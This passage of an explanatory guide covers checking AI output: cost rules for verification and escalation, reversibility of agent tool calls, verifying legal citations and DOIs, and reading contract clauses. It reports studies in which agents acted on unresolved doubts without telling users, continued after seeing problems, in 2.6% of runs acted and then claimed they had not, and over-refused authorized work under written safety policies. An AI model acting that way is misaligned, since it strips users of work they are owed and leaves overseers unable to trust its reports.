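- f is the false positive rate, the share of correct items that the check wrongly flags.
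- r is the cost of clearing a false alarm.

The rule compares the expected loss with and without the check. Without it, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the reviewer spends c on every check, loses L on each error the check misses, and spends r on each false alarm, for an expected total of c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·r. The check is worth doing if this total is less than p·L. Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both totals gives the rule.

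In this example, an item has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a $4 check catches 90% of errors but also flags 15% of correct items, each of which costs $20 to clear. Checking therefore costs an average of 4 + 0.98 × 0.15 × 20 = $6.94 per item. If a wrong item would cost $5,000, the check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × 5,000 = $90, about 13 times its cost. If a wrong item would cost $50, the check prevents an average loss of $0.90, so it wastes about $6 per item. The check breaks even when a wrong item would cost about $386.

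These figures are illustrative, and p is the hardest to know. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of fabricated academic references ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models given the same prompts. A company should estimate p by checking a batch of its own model's output on the intended task, and estimate d and f by testing the checker.

According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a more thorough check is worth its added cost only if that cost is below the loss times the chance of error times the gain in detection. In the $5,000 example, with a 2% chance of error, raising detection from 90% to 98% saves 0.02 × 0.08 × 5,000 = $8 per item, so a second check that costs $30 is not worth it. The paper's model also includes errors that arise after the check, which even a perfect check of the input cannot catch.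 For example, an agent can look up the right account and then write the wrong number in the refund call, so the final check should be on the call itself.

#### Handing the decision to a person

An agent can also pass a decision to a person, which researchers call escalation. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that an agent with perfectly calibrated confidence should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of an error. If a review costs $20, the agent's chance of being right must be at least 99.6% when an error costs $5,000, and at least 60% when an error costs $50. The proof assumes the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 with the reviewer's own accuracy, so a reviewer who is right 97% of the time lowers the threshold for a $5,000 error to 96.6%.

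Overconfidence leads an agent to act below the threshold. In the $5,000 case, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points will act without review when its true chance of being right is only 89.6%. It then accepts an expected loss of $520 to avoid a $20 review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The researchers then treated an error as four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time. Telling it this four-to-one ratio raised the figure to 63.9%, letting it reason at length without the ratio left it at 61.9%, and doing both raised it to 78.8%. Doing both with GPT-5-mini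 raised its figure from 64.7% to 87.1%. These were yes-or-no predictions with a known ratio, which real agents seldom have.

### Irreversible acts and losses to other people

L depends on whether anyone can undo the act. If nobody can recall a $5,000 payment, L is at least $5,000. If the company can reverse the payment for a $50 fee and is sure to notice the mistake in time, L is closer to $50, and the check in the example is no longer worth doing.

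People easily overestimate what they can undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) list three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. The state must have been saved completely, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender later deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0, for calls that only read data, to R4, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders. Their software prompts for approval of calls in R2 and above, where the best available remedy may leave some difference behind.

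The boundaries between these classes are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 148 of those ratings, also with AI assistance. His rating matched the draft for only 75 tools and was higher for 67. A company that adopts such a scheme should rate its own tools and choose the higher class when it is unsure.

A company can easily leave other people's losses out of L because it may not bear them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, estimated the cost of a missed error from the business lost when customers leave. That figure excludes harm to people who were never customers. Suppose a $50 refund goes to the wrong account and the confirmation gives a stranger Ana Ruiz's home address. Valuing the harm to her at $2,000 raises the left side of the rule from $0.90 to about $37, so the check is easily worth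 its cost.

Even a correct total doesn't show who bears the loss. A company can spread the losses from its own $50 mistakes over thousands of refunds, but a customer whose address leaks bears the full harm of a risk she never agreed to. When an action is irreversible and could seriously harm an outsider, always requiring a check is safer than relying on a calculation that depends on a guess about p.

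### Long documents and spot checks

Research papers commonly have about 40 references, so even a small error rate matters. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted a mean of 41.57 in papers from six computational linguistics conferences. The lowest rate of false citations that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured for ChatGPT's court drafts was 1.23%, and the latest was 6.57%. If each of 40 citations independently has a 1.23% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.9877⁴⁰, or about 39%. At 6.57%, it is about 93%.

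There is some evidence that errors cluster. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found higher rates of hallucinated references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. As an extreme case, suppose the 40 citations form ten groups of four, and each group is either all real or all false. With the same average rates of 1.23% and 6.57%, the chance of at least one false citation drops to about 12% and 49% respectively, but an affected document has at least four. Anyone who finds one false citation should therefore check all the others, starting with those on the same point.

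A spot check is a poor way to clear a document. If 2 of 40 citations are false and a reviewer picks 5 at random, the chance of missing both is (38/40) × (37/39) × (36/38) × (35/37) × (34/36), or about 76%. The reviewer would have to check 31 citations for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 39 for a 95% chance of finding both. Even with 4 false citations among the 40, a sample of 5 misses all of them about 57% of the time.

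Sampling is still a reasonable way to estimate p for a tool, because an estimate doesn't require finding every error. But every error in a filing has to be found, because one invented case is enough for a sanction. At the figures above, checking all 40 citations costs about $280, including the cost of false alarms.

### Four verdicts and what they permit

Every check should end in one of four verdicts, and the verdict determines what an agent may do next.

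| Verdict | What the check showed | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The system of record shows that the claim is true | Proceed, if every other claim behind the act has the same verdict |
| Contradicted | The system of record shows that the claim is false | Correct the claim from the record and recheck whatever depends on it, or stop if the act no longer makes sense |
| Not found | A completed search turned up no such item | Remove the claim or ask the user for the source |
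| Undecided | The evidence fits both a true and a false claim | Make one more specific check, then ask someone who can settle it, or stop |

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, define an agent's evidence as the set of all situations that could have produced what the agent has observed. The evidence settles a claim if the claim is true in all of those situations, refutes it if the claim is false in all of them, and otherwise leaves it open.

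The meaning of an empty search result depends on how complete the source is. A company's own database should list all of its accounts, so a completed search that finds no account 40718 refutes the claim that the account exists. A free court database lacks many decisions, so an empty result there leaves open whether a decision exists until someone searches a more complete database. A search that times out provides no evidence, so the claim remains undecided.

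A correction can create new errors. If the contract gives a notice period of 90 days and the draft has 30, the agent should change the number and any termination date it calculated from the old one. If a citation turns out not to exist, the agent must put any replacement it generates through the same checks before continuing.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes three gaps that call for different responses from an AI agent. If the user has left out a required detail, such as which employee named Sarah should get a bonus, the agent should ask for only that detail. If the agent cannot confirm the current state of a record, it should make one limited check and then hand the case to a person. If nobody has approved a binding step, the agent should describe the step and its consequences, then wait for explicit approval.

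Zhao, Zhang and colleagues allow an agent to act on an open claim if the user has settled it or explicitly authorized the act anyway, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the act is still reversible. In practice, agents often don't tell the user. When the researchers gave 13 agents a tool to undo their actions, 12 acted even though a second record matched the request. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

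#### When a search hides the doubt

An agent can reach the right verdict only if its search returns the relevant evidence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave agents requests such as canceling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. They varied what the search returned and counted how often agents went ahead. The table gives the average for 36 earlier agents and the range for three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

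| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| First match only, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| First match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Whenever the search reported the number of matches, the newest models opened the second record and then did not act. Without that number, they had no reason to suspect a second record and acted almost every time. A better model cannot make up for a search tool that returns the first of several matches without indicating that there are others.

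### How often agents stop when they should

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize when they should not go ahead. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

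Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should not. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, in which the models passed an average of 28% of pairs. In the example from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024, while the official registry lists 2025. Comparing an AI draft with its system of record produces this kind of conflict.

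The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change data. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing data and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent had seen it in a tool result and continued anyway. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it had not.

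Each model ran each task once. An AI pipeline wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers each approved at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs. The study predates the newest models, whose results on the reservation tasks suggest that they are more careful when a conflict is visible.

Developers can try to make agents stop more often by changing their instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) compared two such instructions in 12 models. Telling agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing the situations in which they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But all 144 test scenarios had vague, risky instructions, so the results cannot show how often the same prompt would stop properly authorized work.

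Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian included such work in their tests, and some models completed far less of it when their instructions contained a written safety policy. GPT-4o completed only one of 24 authorized tasks, down from 19. The researchers then moved the checks into the surrounding program, which inspects each tool call before it runs and uses a separate model to judge whether the user has approved it. With this arrangement, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24. Across seven models, the program's checks stopped 87.5% to 90.8% of 120 hazardous actions, so roughly one in ten still went through or lacked a proper stop.

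## Checking a citation: existence, identity, quotation, support and current force

A court citation contains several facts that a reviewer can check separately. In *United States v. Washington*, 715 F.3d 975, 985 (6th Cir. 2013), the volume, series and first page (715 F.3d 975) make up the reporter citation. Page 985 is the pinpoint, the exact page that should support the writer's claim.

A reference to a research paper has a similar structure, but it usually has a DOI instead of a reporter citation. A DOI is a permanent identifier that the publisher registers for the paper.

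| Step | Court case | Scholarly reference |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up the volume, series and page | Look up the DOI, or the title if there is no DOI |
| Identity | Compare the case name, court and year | Compare the title, authors, journal and year |
| Quotation | Search the opinion for the exact words | Search the paper for the exact words |
| Pinpoint | Read the cited page | Read the cited page, section or table |
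| Support | Compare the ruling with the claim | Compare the finding with the claim |
| Current force | Look for later decisions that reverse, vacate or overrule it | Look for a retraction or correction |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup is enough to expose invented cases and mismatched names. Someone has to read the opinion to find wrong pinpoints, misquotations and misrepresented rulings. Westlaw and Lexis show subscribers a case's later history when they open it, so they can check its current force before starting the slower reading.

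### Looking up the case and comparing its name

CourtListener, which the nonprofit Free Law Project runs, has a lookup service that finds the citations in a pasted text and searches for each one. It accepts 64,000 characters at a time, or about 50 pages. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists five result codes:

- **200:** the database has a case at that volume and page.
- **404:** the citation has a valid form, but the database has no match.
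- **400:** the series of reports is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- **300:** several cases match. For example, "1 H. 150" leads to one case from Ohio and another from Hawaii.
- **429:** the service did not look the citation up, because the request contained more than 250.

An agent that treats every code except 200 as a sign of a fake citation will make mistakes. A 429 means the service has not checked the citation yet, and a 300 means the agent needs to compare names. The service also skips statutes, law journal articles, short forms such as "id.", and any citation without a volume or page number. A brief can therefore come back without warnings even though the service never checked some of its citations.

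In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which Liu and colleagues use as their example of a non-existent citation. The citation has no volume or page number, so a lookup by number would skip it, and the reviewer has to search by name.

A 200 status shows only that some case exists at that citation. ChatGPT cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* as a 1993 Second Circuit decision at 995 F.2d 348, where *Malcolm* appears. The court and year are also correct for *Malcolm*, so only comparing the case names exposes the error. In a Pennsylvania filing in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer likewise cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a 2019 Pennsylvania decision with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a case from a federal court in New York.

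Comparing names too strictly causes false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial of a checker built on CourtListener. The checker caught the citations that the reviewer had made up, but it also marked real cases as invalid because the brief abbreviated the parties' names. Software should expand abbreviations such as "Dep't" before comparing names, and a person should check any that still differ.

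Some mismatches are ordinary typing errors. Liu and colleagues found more than ten in briefs from before 2022, including one that gave *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 when the volume is 276. According to Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, the federal magistrate judge in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* did not count a citation as fabricated if the case existed and supported the point but was at a different page, or if only the name was wrong. He did count cases that nobody could find by name, and citations that led to something else and had nothing to do with the point. A reviewer can use the same test to decide whether to correct or remove a faulty citation before filing.

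### What each database covers

| Database | Covers | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CourtListener | United States court opinions, free of charge | Many decisions that only Westlaw or Lexis publishes, official page numbers for some opinions, and any sign of whether a case is still good law |
| Westlaw and LexisNexis | United States opinions with page numbers and later history | Free access |
| CanLII | Judgments of all Canadian courts, free of charge and generally complete after 2001 | Many older decisions, and access for automated agents |
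| Crossref | Publishers' records of works with a Crossref DOI, and data on retractions | Works without a DOI, DOIs registered with other agencies, and the full text |
| OpenAlex | Records from Crossref and many other sources, including works without a DOI | The full text of many works, and a human check of records that software has merged |

CourtListener can match about 18.1 million citations, but a real case may still be missing. When Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, the service had no match for 2,854, or about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The briefs predate ChatGPT, so invented cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

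A 10% miss rate makes "not found" weak evidence that a citation is invented. Suppose 5% of the citations in an AI draft are invented and CourtListener has no match for any of them. Of 1,000 citations, 50 invented ones and about 95 real ones would not be found, so roughly two-thirds of the missing cases would be real. The checker that LawNext tried gave the same message for invented cases as for real cases cited only by a Westlaw number.

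If a lookup fails, the reviewer can widen the search by trying the parties' names, looking for the docket number in the named court's records, and testing likely typing errors in the volume and page. If those fail, the reviewer needs Westlaw or Lexis, which some public law libraries offer for free. Cost is an obstacle, since Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query and that PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page. The clerk of the named court can confirm whether the case exists, as the Eleventh Circuit's clerk did for *Varghese*.

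An empty search result is stronger evidence in Canada that a case does not exist. An Ontario tribunal said in 2025 that "a simple search on CanLII" is enough to find out whether a cited case exists. That is a fair assumption for a recent Canadian judgment, but not for one from 1985. A person has to do the search because CanLII does not allow automated agents.

If a full search turns up no copy of a case, the citation cannot stay in the brief, because nobody can read the opinion or show that it supports the argument. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the case is fake.

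The reviewer can look up a research paper by its DOI, much as they would look up a case by its reporter citation, but the DOI may lead to a real paper with a different title and authors from those cited, just as 995 F.2d 348 leads to *Malcolm*. If Crossref has no record of the DOI, another agency may have registered it, such as DataCite, which registers many datasets and preprints. Older articles, books and reports often have no DOI. For those, the reviewer can search OpenAlex by title and then check the journal's table of contents for that year or a library catalog.

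### Search results that only repeat the fake

A search can also turn up a fake case. When Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported the opinion's text along with the order and added working links to the citations inside it, which led to more fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image of the fake opinion and added a disclaimer.

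Westlaw and Lexis now mark opinions that discuss hallucinated authorities. Westlaw puts an editor's note near the top, warning that the document discusses unverified citations that a party's AI tool probably generated. The note usually appears within a day or two of the opinion. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a notice with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark, and planned to let users jump to each suspect citation and see what is wrong with it. Neither company means to link the fake citations to anything, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same reporter citation.

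On June 5, 2026, Lexis had its warning on 889 opinions and Westlaw had its own on 797. The counts differ enough that a missing warning does not prove that every authority mentioned in an opinion is genuine. Software that searches for the warning's exact wording will also sometimes fail. When Westlaw changed its wording in the spring, an alert that the library's writer had set up stopped working.

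Anyone who searches for *Varghese* today will find *Mata* and a 2026 Fifth Circuit decision that mentions the fake case as a warning. Before counting a search result as a match, the reviewer should check that the document has the cited name, court and date at the top or, for a paper, the cited title and authors.

### Finding the quotation and reading the page

Once the right opinion is open, the fastest test is to search its text for the quoted words. The search works best with five to eight consecutive words from a part of the quotation that has no brackets or ellipses, since these mark the writer's own changes. If nothing comes up, the reviewer should first check that the search can find another phrase that is plainly on the page, because hyphens, line breaks and bad scans can hide a genuine quotation. Searching for a shorter phrase may then locate a passage that the writer has altered.

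This test exposes errors in a government lawyer's brief from December 2025. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina checked the brief citation by citation. The lawyer, Rudy Renfer, had attributed the phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered" to *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal*, but neither appears in that opinion.

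Renfer also misquoted *Ohio Valley*. In the brief, review "is limited to" the record that was "before the agency" when it decided. In the opinion, review is "typically limited to" the record "available to the agency", and the sentence goes on to explain why environmental cases of that kind are different. Dropping "typically" makes the rule appear to have no exceptions. A reviewer who checked only the gist would miss the error, but an exact search of the opinion for the quoted words would find no match.

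Misquotation doesn't prove that anyone used AI. One of the older briefs that Liu and colleagues examined attributed the words "so theoretical and broad" to an opinion whose actual words were "so abstract and sweeping". Whether a person or an AI made the error, the reviewer should copy the real words or remove the quotation marks. If nothing like the quotation appears in the cited opinion, the reviewer should also search other opinions for it, because the writer may have attached real words to the wrong case.

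The search should cover quotations from every source, including the other side's papers. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit listed 16 quotations from a single reply brief that it considered suspect. One was attributed to the opponent's brief, which the opponent and the judges had at hand.

The pinpoint needs its own check, and part of that can be done without reading the opinion, by confirming that the cited page falls between the first and last pages of the case. Renfer cited pages 295 and 296 of *Sierra Club v. Department of the Interior*, which ends on page 295. The point he cited it for didn't appear anywhere in the opinion, so correcting the page number would not have fixed the citation.

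If the cited page exists, the reviewer reads it and the pages on either side, since a discussion may begin on one page and end on the next. One brief in the older sample cited page 67 of a Supreme Court case for words on page 68, an error that needs only a corrected page number.

A reviewer often can't check a pinpoint page against a free copy of the opinion. The cited page numbers come from the printed volumes, while a copy from the court's website has its own numbering that starts at 1. Among the opinions that AI agents retrieved in the tests by Liu and colleagues, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. With a readable copy that lacks the printed page numbers, a reviewer can still confirm that the quoted words are in the opinion, but not whether the pinpoint is correct.

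### Does the authority support the claim?

Some citations record a case's history or give background instead of supporting the sentence they follow. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) worked with three legal analysts to separate these from citations that back a legal rule, which made up about 70% of the citations in his two collections. Signals such as "see also" and "but see" help to tell them apart, and "but see" introduces an authority that supports a contrary position.

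When a citation is meant to support a rule, checking the outcome of the case first saves time. An appeals court usually states near the beginning or end of its opinion whether it affirmed or reversed. The reply brief in *Fletcher* cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a case that reversed sanctions against a lawyer, but *Lewis* affirmed them, which a reader can see without following the court's reasoning.

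A citation can state a case's outcome correctly but be wrong about the issue the court decided. Renfer cited *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* three times about adding evidence to an agency's record, but the appeals court had decided whether a court could review the agency's opinion at all. Searching an opinion for the claim's key terms, such as "supplement" or "extra-record", can quickly reveal that it never discusses the subject.

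Errors are hardest to catch when the cited case fits in both outcome and subject, but the court ruled for a different reason. Finding them requires reading the court's reasoning. A brief in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) claimed that the court in *United States v. Anthony* vacated a sentence increase for leading a crime because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone. The court did vacate the increase, but the issue was how to count the participants, and the defendant had admitted that he directed others.

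Topical similarity also misleads software. In Verma's tests, language models caught nearly every citation to an unrelated case but only 37% to 61% of wrong pinpoints in court opinions. They missed the others mostly because the page was on the right subject. People also disagree on some citations. When all three analysts judged the same citations, they were unanimous on nine of ten from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a careful reviewer will sometimes end with "undecided". The reviewer should then ask a colleague or choose a clearer authority.

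A citation can be false even when the legal claim attached to it is true. The court in *Fivehouse* found that Renfer's legal arguments were valid but his quotations and descriptions of cases were not. A reviewer who knows the field may miss such errors by recognizing the claim as correct and not reading the opinion. The same can happen when a widely accepted scientific claim is followed by a reference to a paper that measured something else.

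### Current force

Lawyers use a citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, to check whether a case is still good law. It lists every later decision that cites the case and flags those that limit or overturn it. A flag is a reason to read the later decision, because the court may have rejected a part of the case that has nothing to do with the claim it is cited for.

The appeals court in Washington published its decision in *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a parole appeal unrelated to the Experian case, at 370 F.3d 1223. It then vacated the judgment on rehearing, on other grounds, at 391 F.3d 250. Lawyers can still cite the first decision, and one brief in the collection that Liu and colleagues used did so, giving the later history in the same citation. Without that history, a reader would take the vacated judgment for a binding one.

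CourtListener has no citator signals, but someone without a citator subscription can search it for later opinions that cite the case, preferably from the same court and on the same point. Recent decisions that rely on the case are good evidence that it still stood when the judges wrote them. They don't rule out a later reversal or a new statute, so the verdict stays undecided until someone uses a citator.

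For a paper, the reviewer should check the publisher's page for a retraction or correction notice, because a copy saved before the notice appeared won't include it. The reviewer should then search the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref has made freely available. For a preprint, the reviewer should also check whether the cited number changed in a later version.

### Does retrieval make the checks unnecessary?

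Vendors can connect the drafting model to a database of real cases, and these connections are getting easier to use. O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, announced a free connector that lets Claude and other AI agents search CourtListener and verify citations. An agent that looks up each reporter citation and compares the case name will catch most invented cases.

Retrieval helps much less with the later steps, because the model can still put quotation marks around words it did not copy from the source. In the *Farris* brief, which CoCounsel drafted, the Sixth Circuit singled out three real authorities with false quotations attributed to them. To rule out a mix-up, the judges looked for similar wording in other authorities and found none. The lawyer, Steven Howe, had edited the draft for six hours without noticing the false quotations.

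Elrod wrote in February 2026 that hallucinations are now often false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases. Invented cases were still the largest group in LawDistrict's count. But if more lawyers use tools with retrieval, a larger share of the remaining errors should be ones that lawyers can find only by reading the cited case.

The rates of 17% to 33% in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older versions of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products. They include wrong answers as well as answers whose cited source did not support them, so they are not rates of invented cases. *Farris* shows that a product Howe's office acquired in August 2025 could still make such errors, but a single case cannot show how often.

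Lawyers' own accounts are poor evidence about particular products. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the lawyer suggested that AI features in LexisNexis had produced her fake cases, and the judge rejected this because she offered no details or examples. The lawyer in *Fletcher* blamed summaries on free websites. The Fifth Circuit checked three of those sites and found none of the false quotations in their summaries of the cases she had cited. *Farris* is better evidence, because Howe admitted using CoCounsel and had filed his brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results".

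### One citation, step by step

Howe was arguing against a longer sentence for his client, John Farris, whom the trial judge had found to be a leader in a drug operation. He wrote that the Sixth Circuit "has reversed role enhancements on similar facts" and cited *Washington*, 715 F.3d at 985, as the source of the words "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient".

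**Existence.** A search for 715 F.3d 975 finds a case. The legal research site Midpage gives that citation for *United States v. Sherry Washington* (2013).

**Identity.** The entry gives the Sixth Circuit as the court and May 14, 2013 as the date. The name, court and year match Howe's citation, so the case's identity is also confirmed.

**Quotation.** The judges in *Farris* looked for the quoted words in *Washington* and did not find them, which contradicts this part of the claim. A reviewer could delete the quotation and stop here, but the rest of the sentence might still be true, so it is worth checking.

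**Pinpoint.** The court's PDF of the opinion has its own page numbers and doesn't mark the F.3d pages, so a reader can't tell from it where page 985 begins. The Sixth Circuit places the ruling on the enhancement at pages 983–84, which means page 985 is probably wrong as well. Confirming this requires Westlaw, Lexis or the printed volume.

**Support.** Howe cited *United States v. Washington* (2013) for the opposite of its actual result. Judge Bernice Donald writes in her first paragraph that the trial judge "properly enhanced" the sentence because of Sherry Washington's role as a leader or organizer, and that the appeals court affirmed. The facts were not similar either, since Washington ran a scheme that billed the Detroit public schools for wellness services.

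**Current force.** The false claim needs no further check. But suppose Howe's opponent wanted to cite *Washington* for a claim it does support, that appeals courts should defer to the trial judge on whether a defendant was a leader. The Sixth Circuit relied on *Washington* for that point in *United States v. Christian* (2015), as did a later decision on FindLaw, from 2018 at the earliest. Both are good signs, but the claim remains undecided until the opponent runs *Washington* through a citator.

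The verdict on Howe's sentence is "contradicted". Replacing the quotation or the page number would not fix it, because the case helps the prosecution. He would have had to remove the sentence and check his other papers for the same quotation, which he had repeated in his reply brief.

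## Checking a contract clause

Anyone can look up *United States v. Washington* in a public database, but a contract usually exists only in the files of the companies that signed it. No outside index can show whether the contract has a clause 12.2, and the companies' files may also hold drafts and standard forms that neither party signed.

Even the right clause can mislead someone who reads it alone. It may refer to other clauses or use terms defined on another page. Another document may also override it under an order-of-precedence term, which determines which document governs if two conflict. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test with planted contract errors, cites a lawsuit against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase over two agreements with conflicting clauses on how to settle disputes.

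In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) describe a distribution agreement that limits "Trademarks" to the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, whether the distributor must report the use of a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit. The model answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

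### The usual term in place of the agreed one

A model that hasn't been given a clause can still write a likely one, because its training text contains many similar contracts. Arbel and Hoffman measured how good such guesses are in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). They hid one important clause in each of 119 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly in 2026. Six models read the rest of the contract and a short scenario, then chose among four possible terms.

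The models chose correctly 87% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman then had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal term. Accuracy was 93.6% for clauses that followed it and 59.8% for clauses that did not. The sorting may contain mistakes, and Arbel and Hoffman treat this result as suggestive.

All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual term. One clause let a licensee pass its rights to any third party without the licensor's consent. For two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer, so asking a second model would not have exposed the error.

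In a separate experiment with three contracts, the models were right 88% of the time when given the rest of the contract and still 68% of the time when given only its title. One of the three was a bottle supply contract with a hidden clause that let the supplier charge current prices, or material prices plus storage, for surplus stock. The models answered the main question about this contract correctly in 84 runs. They didn't get the price right in any of those runs, and in 81 of them they chose the price printed in section 1.

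Hiding a clause is artificial, but a model can also lack the relevant text when retrieval misses the clause or nobody has uploaded the amendment. Companies tend to negotiate a term when the usual one doesn't suit them, so a model may guess worst on the clauses they care about most.

Occasionally a model ignores text it was given. *BLT* (2023) made a small but important change to sections of the US Code and asked models to return the changed text. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in 17 of 1,000 attempts, presumably from its training. Newer models may do this less often. Few private contracts are in the training text, but many standard forms are public and may be in it.

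### From the signed documents to the clause

Suppose a company wants to leave a maintenance contract before it renews on March 1, 2027, and the AI reports that clause 12.2 requires 30 days' notice. The reviewer should collect the signed documents, find the clause by its exact words, look up its defined terms and cross-references, apply the amendments, look for exceptions, and then calculate the deadline.

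The signed set includes the agreement, every amendment, the schedules and exhibits, any order forms, and any outside document the agreement incorporates, such as a policy on the supplier's website. A gap in the numbering, such as an Amendment 2 without an Amendment 1, means the set is incomplete. The reviewer should compare the party names, dates and signature pages, and ask the person who manages the contract about side letters. If doubt remains, the other party can confirm the list of documents. Chambers, a publisher of legal rankings, calls it a "boundary failure" when an AI system reads the documents it was given correctly but misses a qualification in a schedule or related agreement outside the review.

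The reviewer then asks the AI for the exact sentence behind its answer and searches the signed agreement for it, as with a quotation from a court opinion. The reviewer can also search for "renew", "notice" and "terminate", because the clause number may be wrong or several clauses may cover the subject. In the example, "30 days" appears only in the payment terms. Clause 12.2 renews the contract for another year unless a party gives "Notice at least 90 days before the Renewal Date". This contradicts the AI's figure, but the 90-day period may also be out of date.

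### Defined terms and cross-references

The capital letters in "Notice" and "Renewal Date" suggest that the contract defines both terms. In the example, clause 1 defines the Renewal Date as March 1 and Notice as a written notice under clause 18. Clause 18 requires the notice to be delivered by courier to the supplier's registered office and treats it as given on the day it arrives. An email would not end the contract, even if the company sent it in time.

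Retrieval often leaves out the definitions a clause depends on. In Wu and Xiao's tests on commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included the relevant definition. They also gave GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 multiple-choice questions, and it answered 78.7% correctly without the definition and 84.0% with it. Adding the definition corrected 163 answers, but it also made 83 correct answers wrong and left 157 still wrong. One likely reason for the remaining errors is that a definition may itself refer to an exhibit or another clause, which the reviewer then has to read too.

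These rates are uncertain because models wrote the questions and the answer key. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the sources, both agreed with the key on only 13. Agreement was higher for questions about an invented vocabulary, where both agreed with the key on 18 of 20. DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of the vocabulary questions about common words with a new meaning, compared with 15% for words in their usual sense. Its overall accuracy on the vocabulary questions rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the source's definition, but only to 71% when it wrote its own.

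The model's stated confidence did not help identify errors on redefined words (AUROC 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). A reviewer should therefore look up every capitalized term that affects the answer, including ordinary words such as "Products" or "Term", even when the AI reports high confidence.

### Amendments and versions

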